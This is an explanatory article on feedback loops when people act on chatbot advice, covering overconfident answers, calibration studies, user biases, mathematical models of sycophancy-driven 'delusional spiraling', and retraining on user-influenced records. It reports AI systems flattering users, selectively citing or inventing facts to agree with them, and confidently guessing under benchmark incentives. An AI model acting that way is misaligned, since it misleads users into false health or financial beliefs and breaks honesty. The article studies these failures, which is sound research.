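# Feedback loops between users and AI systems when wrong advice is acted on

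## How the feedback loop works, step by step

People ask AI chatbots for advice on health, money and other subjects, and some act on the answers. The chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to generate answers. When a user acts on wrong advice, the result can change what the user believes and what the system later outputs to that user or to other people. This cycle is a feedback loop. It can correct a mistake, as when the advice fails and the user notices, but it can also strengthen one. When one error makes the next more likely or larger, the process is called an error cascade.

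### The five steps

1. **Answer.** The AI system gives an unjustified answer, meaning one stated with more confidence than the system's evidence supports.
2. **Acceptance.** A user who already leans that way believes it.
3. **Action.** The user does something on the strength of it.
4. **Outcome.** Something happens, which the action may or may not have caused.
5. **Return.** The outcome gets back into the loop and changes later beliefs or later answers.

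Suppose Anna has had a cough for a week after a cold, and she firmly believes that a certain herbal supplement clears coughs. She asks a chatbot how quickly it works. The chatbot answers that most people improve within ten days, although no good trial supports the claim. Anna takes the supplement, and ten days later her cough is gone. Suppose also that 90 of every 100 people with such a cough recover in that time whatever they take. Anna doesn't know this, so she credits the supplement and tells the chatbot that it worked. The next time she has a cough, she will be more confident that the supplement works, and the chatbot's answer may be worded more confidently too.

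Investors can make the same mistake in a rising market. A chatbot confidently recommends a poor share, the buyer sees it gain 6% in a year, and he concludes that the chatbot picks shares well. The market as a whole gained 15% that year. He can find this out by checking a market index, but Anna has no way to find out what her cough would have been like without the supplement.

### False answers and unjustified answers

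An answer is false if it doesn't match the facts, and unjustified if it is stated with more confidence than the evidence supports. An answer can be one without being the other. A chatbot that makes up a dose and happens to get it right has given a true but unjustified answer. One that answers "possibly, but the evidence is thin" may turn out to be wrong without having overstated the evidence.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make a similar distinction in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They propose to reserve the word "hallucination", the usual name for a language model's fabrications, for confident errors, and to treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis. "Unjustified answer" is a wider term because it includes answers that are right by luck, which we need to include when describing the loop. Even if Anna's supplement did help a little, the chatbot had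 no grounds for its claim, and her success would encourage her to trust it on a later question that it gets wrong.

An outsider can sometimes tell that an answer lacks grounds without knowing the right answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Even a correct date would have been a guess. Yona and colleagues use the same sort of consistency in their remedy, under which a model should word an answer confidently only if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. This check catches guesses that vary but misses a falsehood that the model repeats every time, and Yona and colleagues see no cure for those errors except more knowledge.

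Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Because calibration describes many answers together, it can be of little use to someone with one question. A system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues point out, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Anna needs that ability to distinguish them, called discrimination, more than she needs calibration.

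### Why language models state wrong answers confidently

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. The team proves that, leaving aside small correction terms, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always output "I don't know" would escape this lower bound, but it would fail to match the text.

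In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model and judge progress largely by benchmarks, or standard tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of success therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

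Their proposed repair is to announce a confidence threshold *t* with each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and the 10% guess now loses eight points on average.

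At least one prominent benchmark already works this way. The AA-Omniscience test, run by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis (2025), gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which amounts to a confidence threshold of one half. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. The lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that abstained on 99% of the questions it did not get right. A model that knows little loses few correct answers by abstaining, but a capable model can lose many. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as is typical in published results.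 Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers, a loss that few companies would want in a product they sell.

The incentive explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not test it by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate the two empirically. Some evidence does point to post-training. OpenAI's plots for its 2023 model GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that calibration was good before reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model by rewarding preferred outputs, and worse after it.

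How overconfident models are depends heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models of the 2024–25 generation. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on easy questions and greatly overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they claimed a 34.2% chance of success, but the real chance was 9.6%.

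A newer model did even worse on much harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average forecast for the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since a solved problem had received a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The gap may not carry over to medical advice, because the model was predicting its success on problems it had selected, and Khaitan and colleagues did not ask how sure it was of an answer it had already given.

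There is also evidence that models are not uniformly overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the single human tester's 0.105. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than this guesser would.

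However, good calibration on one test does not seem to carry over to others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave models a chart-reading quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on average and got 84.3% right, while GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% and got 97.1% right. A user who saw "98%" from each model could not have told which was more accurate. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Sánchez writes for a company and his own audit found several of his conclusions sensitive to the grading method. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a narrow task, attributing answers to authors by age, and found that stated confidence was not a useful guide to correctness for five of six leading models.

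Most users never see a confidence percentage, only the tone of an answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the problem was that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

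### Why the user accepts the answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. With a chatbot, it begins with the user's question. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, describes users who ask leading questions and stop as soon as they get a fluent answer. Anna asked how quickly the supplement works without ever asking whether it does.

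Sycophancy is the corresponding tendency in AI systems to agree with or validate the user regardless of the facts. When both tendencies are present, Anna gets her own opinion back from what looks like an independent source and counts it as a second opinion.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. If the leaflet in Anna's box states that no trial has found a benefit, she shows the weak form by following the chatbot without reading the leaflet, and the strong form by reading it and still following the chatbot. The standard illustration comes from a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier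 and colleagues. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist.

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, for whatever reason. It is broader than automation bias because it includes cases where the user sees no evidence against the advice. It is hard to establish in someone like Anna, who might have taken the supplement without asking anybody. To measure the chatbot's influence, a researcher has to know what she believed and intended before the chatbot answered.

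### The four return routes

The outcome can come back by four routes, and they differ in whom they affect.

The shortest feedback loop runs through the user's memory and doesn't require the chatbot to change. Anna remembers that she took the supplement and recovered, and she considers this when making her next decision.

The second route is the conversation itself. Once Anna has typed "it worked", her report becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next answers. Some systems also keep a user memory, notes that carry over between conversations, so her report can shape answers months later. The report will look like a fact about Anna's health, though it is only her interpretation of one recovery.

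Ratings are a third route. Many developers train their models on human judgements of which answers are better, and some of those judgements can come from users. If Anna clicks a thumbs-up, her approval may help shape a later model that other people use. But she may well click when she reads the answer, ten days before she knows how her cough will turn out, in which case the rating shows only that the answer pleased her.

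The last route is through records. Anna may praise the supplement on a public forum, or her doctor may note it in her file. These records can enter the training data if developers later retrain the model, which means fitting a new version to data gathered while the old one was in use. The danger is that retraining treats what people wrote or decided as ground truth, the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues note that language models can replicate factual errors in their training text, and a retrained model has no simple way to detect that an earlier version helped produce those errors.

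### When the loop corrects an error and when it strengthens one

The strength of the loop depends partly on how soon the outcome comes. With a cough, Anna would have a rough idea within days of whether the advice worked. If she took a supplement to prevent heart disease, decades might pass first, and in the meantime she could ask, rate and recommend many times without seeing a result that gave her reason to stop.

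The outcome must also be clear evidence for or against the advice. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplement works, and that if it does, it raises the share of people who recover within ten days from 90 in 100 to 95 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her recovery multiplies her odds by 95/90, so her belief should rise from 60% to about 61%. But if she wrongly assumes that only 50 in 100 people recover untreated, the multiplier becomes 95/50, and a correct calculation raises her belief to 74%.

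A failure would have been much stronger evidence. If she had still been coughing on the tenth day, her belief should have dropped from 60% to 43%, and under her mistaken assumptions it would have dropped to 13%. But nine in ten people in her position, or slightly more, never see a failure, and a user who does can explain it away by deciding that she started too late.

A single user usually can't see what would have happened without the advice. A clinical trial has a comparison group to show this, and the investor can compare his results with an index. A developer with many users can judge the advice better than Anna only if the reports that come back are representative. Suppose 1,000 users with her cough take a useless supplement, and 900 of them recover. If half of those who recover report it, but only one in ten of those who don't, the developer sees 450 successes and 10 failures, an apparent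 success rate of 98%. The problem is worse when the action itself helps make the prediction come true (a self-fulfilling prediction), because the outcome then seems to confirm the answer.

A visible loss can end the loop. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion in which people who had seen an algorithm err later avoided its advice, even when it plainly outperformed human judgement. This is a crude correction, because the user may abandon a system that is better than her own guesses, and if she leaves without giving feedback, her earlier praise stays in the ratings and records.

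Each kind of evidence reaches only part of this loop, or reaches all of it at some cost in realism or proof.

| Kind of evidence | Steps it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | All five, but only as consequences of assumptions | Real users and systems may not fit the assumptions |
| Experiments on people | Acceptance and action; also outcome and return through memory, if participants learn their results | Tasks are short and stakes usually low |
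| Tests of AI systems | Answer; return through the conversation or through retraining | Researchers often script the user |
| Records from systems in use | Answer and return in chat logs; action and outcome in hospital data | Records seldom link all the steps or show what would have happened otherwise |
| Case reports | Potentially all five, in one person | They cannot show how common the sequence is, and rarely prove its cause |

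## Mathematical models of one user and one chatbot

The simplest feedback loop to model mathematically has one user, one chatbot and one yes-or-no question. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop to test whether sycophancy could make even a user who reasons correctly become certain of something false. They call this "delusional spiraling", a term for cases in which people come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

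### One round of the conversation

The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but the user doesn't know this and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, comparable to the day's headlines. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
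3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, and it may make the fact up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and starts the next round with the new belief.

Suppose a user says she has doubts about the flu shot. One of the day's facts is a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other is a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link.

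The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a round is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues varied it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. That threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act dangerously, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

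The chatbot agrees with whatever the user has just said, so its rule does not favour the falsehood. The first simulated user is "naive", meaning that she wrongly takes every reply to be impartial, although her calculations are correct.

### Why agreement builds on itself

With an impartial chatbot, very few users became certain of the falsehood. The share was significantly higher at a sycophancy rate of only 10%, and it reached one half at 100%. A chatbot that is always sycophantic passes on no information about the world, so the opinion the user ends up certain of is a matter of chance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis raise her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth.

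The rest of this subsection calculates the size of the effect using Chandra and colleagues' settings, but the arithmetic does not come from their paper. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 99% is odds of 99. The naive user thinks a message supporting the falsehood would have probability 3/5 if the falsehood were true and 2/5 if it were not. Each such message therefore multiplies her odds for the falsehood by 1.5, and each message against it divides them by 1.5.

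Starting from 50%, she needs 12 more confirming messages than contrary ones to reach 99%, because 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5^12 is about 130 while 1.5^11 is only about 86. She needs fewer if she already leans towards the false belief, with ten from 70% and six from 90%.

Her lean also changes the messages she gets. If her confidence in the falsehood is *q*, the chatbot's next message supports it with probability

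π*q* + 0.4(1 − π).

The first term comes from sycophantic rounds and the second from impartial ones. At a sycophancy rate of 50%, the result is 45% for an undecided user and 65% for one who is 90% sure of the falsehood. The conversation tends to move the undecided user towards the truth and the confident user further from it, with the turning point at 60% confidence in the falsehood.

When the sycophancy rate is below one in six, the probability stays under one half no matter how sure the user is. A user who becomes certain of the falsehood after a run of misleading messages will then tend to move back toward the truth. This qualifies the result for a 10% sycophancy rate, because Chandra and colleagues count everyone who ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, including users who later recover.

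To separate sycophancy from plain error, they also simulated a chatbot that makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. A random error can raise the user's confidence in a falsehood, but that doesn't make the next error more likely to support the falsehood.

### Limiting the chatbot to true statements

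One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a "factual" sycophant, which can only report one of the two facts it has drawn and picks the one that best suits the user. They compare it to a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but is still trained to win users' approval. Fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate, and the rise was significant at 10%.

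True facts alone can mislead the user because some of them support a false belief. When the user voices that belief, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time.

The table shows the chance that a naive user ever becomes 99% certain of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues present their rates as charts, so these figures come from a separate calculation that applies the standard random-walk formula to their settings. The calculation sets no limit on the number of rounds, so the figures for a 100-round conversation would be somewhat lower.

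| Share of rounds with sycophancy or random error | Sycophantic, may invent facts | Errs at random | Sycophantic, true facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 9% | 6% |

At a sycophancy rate of 100%, the chatbot limited to true facts would mislead about 15% of users, compared with 50% for the one allowed to invent them. Most of this difference depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from, a number Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten facts, the chance that at least one supports the falsehood is over 99%, so a sycophantic chatbot would hardly ever need to invent one. A real chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts available on most disputed questions, so the model probably overstates how much a truthfulness rule would help.

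### Warning the user

The second remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The "informed" user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but doesn't know how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot.

A calculation from these settings shows how the warning protects her. If she voices the falsehood in the first round and the chatbot agrees, her confidence rises from 50% to 53%, while a naive user's would rise to 60%. If the chatbot disagrees, her confidence falls to 40%, as a naive user's would, because a sycophantic chatbot that can invent facts never disagrees.

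In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the informed users learned, on average, how sycophantic their chatbot was. When the rate was high, they discounted its replies, and their belief about the original question stayed near 50%. Far fewer informed users than naive users became certain of the falsehood, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% the number was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. That number declined at rates of 60% and above, because sycophancy is easier to detect in a chatbot that nearly always agrees. Random errors again did less harm than sycophancy, except at rates of 80% and above, where users found them harder to detect.

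When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, the informed user did worse with the factual sycophant than with one that could invent facts. The rate with the factual sycophant was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot at 20% sycophancy and above. They suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, and the probabilities support this. In a sycophantic round, the chatbot that can invent facts always agrees with a user who voices the falsehood, but the factual one agrees only 64% of the time, so it looks more impartial.

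They compare the result to "Bayesian persuasion" in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

The informed user's remaining risk is small, however. Because she knows the chatbot's strategy, her beliefs are well calibrated. Across all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, she is right about 99% of the time when she is 99% sure. Her chance of ever becoming 99% certain of the falsehood, averaged over those rates, is therefore at most 1 in 99, although it can be higher at some rates. A naive user at 50% sycophancy faces a risk about thirty times greater. The model therefore supports the claim that trusting users are vulnerable much more strongly than the claim that well-informed users are.

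Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when there are many users, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Warnings may also work less well in practice than in the model. The paper describes two users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

### What a real outcome would add

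The user in this model never acts on her beliefs, so she experiences no outcome that could show she was wrong. An outcome can be added to the same calculation as further evidence.

Suppose a user is 90% sure of a false claim, and six net confirmations from a chatbot raise her confidence to 99%. She acts on the claim and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. This divides her odds by ten, which cancels about six confirmations and lowers her confidence to 91%. A result that was equally likely either way would have left her at 99%. If she goes back, at 91%, to a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 50%, she will typically reach 99% again in fewer than 20 rounds.

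Many everyday outcomes are closer to the uninformative kind. Anna's recovery from her cough provides only about an eighth as much evidence for the supplement as one confirming message, though she would count it as more than one and a half messages if she wrongly thought that only half of untreated people recover. If her cough persisted, that would offset fewer than two confirming messages, so a few more agreeable replies could leave her more confident in the supplement than she was before it failed.

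Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add steady outside evidence to a different model. They describe the user's belief by *H*, the logarithm of her odds on the false view, so that zero means undecided. Without feedback, her belief returns to a resting point. Sycophancy pushes it away from zero with a strength *a*, the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she likes flattery. For a user with no initial lean whose own belief dynamics have a rate of *r* in each direction, the equation is

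d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

The last term grows faster than *H*, which keeps her belief from growing without limit. When *a* is less than 2*r*, she becomes undecided again. Above that threshold, the undecided state is unstable and she becomes confident in one side or the other. A small initial lean helps determine which. If *r* is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1. Solving the equation gives a final confidence of about 83% for *a* = 1.5 and about 90% for *a* = 2.

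Steady evidence for the truth subtracts a constant from the right-hand side. If that constant is large enough, the false resting point disappears and the user's belief moves back toward the truth. In the same example, the evidence must exceed about 0.33 when *a* is 1.5 and about 0.90 when *a* is 2. Increasing the feedback by a third nearly triples the evidence needed to correct the user's belief, so correction takes much less evidence early on.

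The evidence in this model still comes through the chatbot. If the chatbot picks sources that suit the user, as Chandra and colleagues' factual sycophant does, the evidence becomes part of the feedback and strengthens it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore advise users to check where the evidence comes from. They also assume that an informed user has almost no liking for flattery, which removes the feedback, so their model can't be used to test whether warnings work. They did not fit the model to data from real users.

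### When the chatbot changes during the conversation

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has a fixed sycophancy rate and responds only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a user's growing confidence can make its later replies more extreme. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this two-way process "bidirectional belief amplification". They say a chatbot has "beliefs" only in the sense that it can play the part of someone who has them.

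A simulation meant to illustrate the idea had two copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One copy played a user with a given level of paranoia, who opened by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

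Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. The analysis adjusted for the pairing of personas, the point in the conversation, and each side's tendency to stay as paranoid as it already was. Without those adjustments, two speakers who kept to their assigned parts could have appeared to influence each other.

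These simulations are weak evidence about people. The same language model produced the user, the chatbot and the ratings, so a habit of matching the other speaker's tone could appear on both sides and look like mutual persuasion. The researchers also instructed some chatbots to reinforce paranoia, which may have made the effect stronger than with an ordinary assistant. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and they present the study as a proof of concept. Real conversations do give some support to the idea that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model with influence in both directions fit chat logs better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot.

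### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues say that they chose their settings arbitrarily but tried to keep them plausible, and that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. The exact figures do. If each fact pointed to the truth with probability 80% instead of 60%, the sycophancy rate above which a false belief sustains itself would rise from 17% to about 38%. If the probability were 55%, the threshold would fall to 9%. The loop is therefore most dangerous on questions where the available facts are mixed. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50–70% of the time, which is above all three thresholds, but they offer it only as an order of magnitude.

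A fixed rate of sycophancy may be unrealistic. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested recent chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Several behaviours associated with such spirals became more common as the chatbots received more of the preceding conversation. If sycophancy increases in the same way, a model with a fixed rate would underestimate the danger late in a long conversation.

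Other simplifications exaggerate the danger. Each round in the model brings new, independent facts, and the user is right to count them separately. A real chatbot often repeats an argument in new words, and a careful user would give the repetition no extra weight. The simulated user also discusses one question for up to 100 rounds without consulting anyone else, and she always reveals which answer she favours. A neutral question would give a sycophantic chatbot no stated opinion to agree with.

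Models that reduce a belief to yes or no also leave out a good deal. How well a supplement works often depends on the dose and on who takes it, and a user can be wrong about one of these factors while learning something true about the other.

Chandra and colleagues expect real users to do worse than their ideal reasoner, which they regard as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That doesn't follow for the naive user, whose trust in the chatbot is itself a mistake. A stubborn person who treated each message as multiplying the odds by 1.1 would need 49 net confirmations to get from 50% to 99%, compared with 12 for the ideal reasoner, and might well lose interest first. The Decoder's report on the paper, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, also says that real users are likely to behave very differently, and that the model doesn't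 show how often such spirals happen with today's chatbots.

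## Mathematical models of systems retrained on the decisions they influenced

A chatbot that flatters a user mainly puts that user at risk. When developers retrain a system on records of what its users wrote and decided, an error can also reach people who never saw the original answer. Some developers also train on user ratings, but most of the mathematical models cover training on records.

Much of this work concerns hospital prediction models, which use data on earlier patients to estimate a new patient's chance of an outcome such as death. The feedback loop has the same steps as with a conversational AI, though these models produce a number instead of a conversation, and the outcome gets back to the model through the hospital's records.

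### Performative prediction

Medical predictions are hard to check because doctors act on them before the outcome arrives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem by contrasting two other forecasts. A rainfall forecast has no effect on the rain, but a news report that oil will cost $20 more next week may make people buy at once, which can push up the price.

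Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues started the mathematical study of such predictions in machine learning in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in their 2023 survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, that self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions are both examples.

In this theory, the data depend on the model in use. Let *J*(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ on data gathered while model φ was in use. Retraining replaces the current model φ with the θ that minimizes *J*(φ, θ). The new model changes the data again, so the developers repeat the process. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest possible performative risk, *J*(θ, θ), which is its average error on the data it produces.

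*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model:

εβ/γ < 1.

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, and β/γ limits how much the best-fitting model changes when the data do. Their product, εβ/γ, is the largest factor by which a change can be multiplied in one round of retraining. If it is 0.5, each update is at most half as large as the one before, so the updates shrink toward zero.

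A model that is stable under retraining can still perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk whenever εβ/γ is between one half and one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that even a well-calibrated model, whose predictions match the outcomes they bring about, can have the highest possible performative risk.

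Low performative risk does not guarantee good results, because it measures only accuracy. If a model predicted that every patient would die, and doctors responded by withdrawing treatment so that every patient died, the model's error would be zero.

### When human decisions stand in for the truth

In many jobs the records contain only what a person decided, and nobody learns whether the decision was right. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) models this situation. In its example, a company's program suggests diagnoses to doctors, and the company trains the next version on the diagnoses the doctors then make. A diagnosis doesn't change the patient's true disease, but finding out what that disease is may take several specialists. The company therefore treats the doctors' diagnoses as ground truth and also grades the program by how often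 it matches them.

Sühr and colleagues measure the quality of an answer, *U*, by its closeness to the truth. Their "collaborative characteristic function" gives the quality of the decisions people make with a model of quality *U*:

Δ(*U*) = *U* + δ.

The term δ is the average amount by which people improve the model's answers, and it is negative if people make the answers worse. Sühr and colleagues assume that the next version of the model reproduces the human decisions perfectly. So if doctors turn suggestions that are 70% right into diagnoses that are 80% right, the next version's suggestions will be 80% right.

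A stable point is a level of quality at which δ is practically zero, so each new version is about as good as the last. If people never make the model's answers worse, quality can't fall from one version to the next, and it eventually reaches a stable point. If people never improve the answers, quality can't rise, and it may fall until it reaches a stable point.

Real users may improve a poor model and make a good one worse, or do the reverse. If the function is continuous, it has at least one stable point. It can have several, and the quality of the first version may determine which one the company reaches. The company can see that its versions have stopped changing, but it can't tell whether they stopped at a good level without the ground truth.

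### The knapsack study

To estimate such a function, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known right answer. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person sees 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The score is the value of the chosen set as a percentage of the best possible value. 1,408 people in the UK completed the study, solving ten problems each, and the analysis covers 1,289 of them.

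Sühr and colleagues tested whether money improves decisions by paying participants without AI help either no bonus or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. Participants averaged 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one, with no statistically significant differences. The researchers did not vary the bonus for people who had AI help, so they did not directly test whether money makes people check recommendations more carefully.

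Other participants saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%. People scored 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest, while a comparison group without AI help scored 90.9%. People improved on the weakest model by more than 17 points but on the strongest by only about half a point, which was not significantly different from zero. Sühr and colleagues estimate from these results that model quality would settle at around 92% of the maximum value with repeated retraining. If each new version copied people's decisions perfectly, a company that started with the 72% model would have an 89% model after one update.

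The 92% figure is an extrapolation, because nobody retrained a model on the participants' answers. All six models had learned from optimal solutions, and Sühr and colleagues joined the six measured points with straight lines. The estimated endpoint is only about one percentage point above what people achieved alone.

The task also made mistakes unusually easy to correct. The screen showed the value of the participant's own solution next to that of the recommendation, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a suggested diagnosis has no such numbers to compare. Some participants still submitted the worse solution, and those who rejected a good model's recommendation were especially likely to do so.

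### How small rates of correction and damage add up

A simpler calculation, which is not from Sühr and colleagues' paper and uses invented rates, shows how the balance between correction and damage works out over many versions. Let *e* be the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Users correct a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoil a share *b* of the right ones, and the next version copies the result. Its error rate is

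*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*.

The first term is the errors users miss, and the second is the errors they add. If *b* and *c* stay constant, the error rate settles at *b*/(*b* + *c*).

Overreliance lowers *c*, and confirmation bias can raise *b*. For example, if a chatbot correctly tells Anna that no good trial supports her supplement, but she writes on a forum that the supplement works, she has replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

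The two groups of users in the table start with the same model. The careless group corrects 20% of errors and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones, while the careful group corrects 60% of errors and changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones.

| Version | Errors, careless group | Answers left unchanged, careless group | Errors, careful group | Answers left unchanged, careful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
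| First | 10% | 93.5% | 10% | 92.2% |
| Second | 12.5% | 93.1% | 5.8% | 94.6% |
| Third | 14.4% | 92.8% | 4.2% | 95.6% |
| Long run | 20% | 92.0% | 3.2% | 96.1% |

The model gets worse even though the careless group corrects errors at four times the rate at which it spoils right answers. The model starts with nine right answers for every wrong one, so it improves only if users correct errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right answers. If only 1% of its answers were wrong, that ratio would have to exceed 99. An accurate model is therefore harder to improve in this way than a poor one, and the same careless group would reduce a 40% error rate to 20%.

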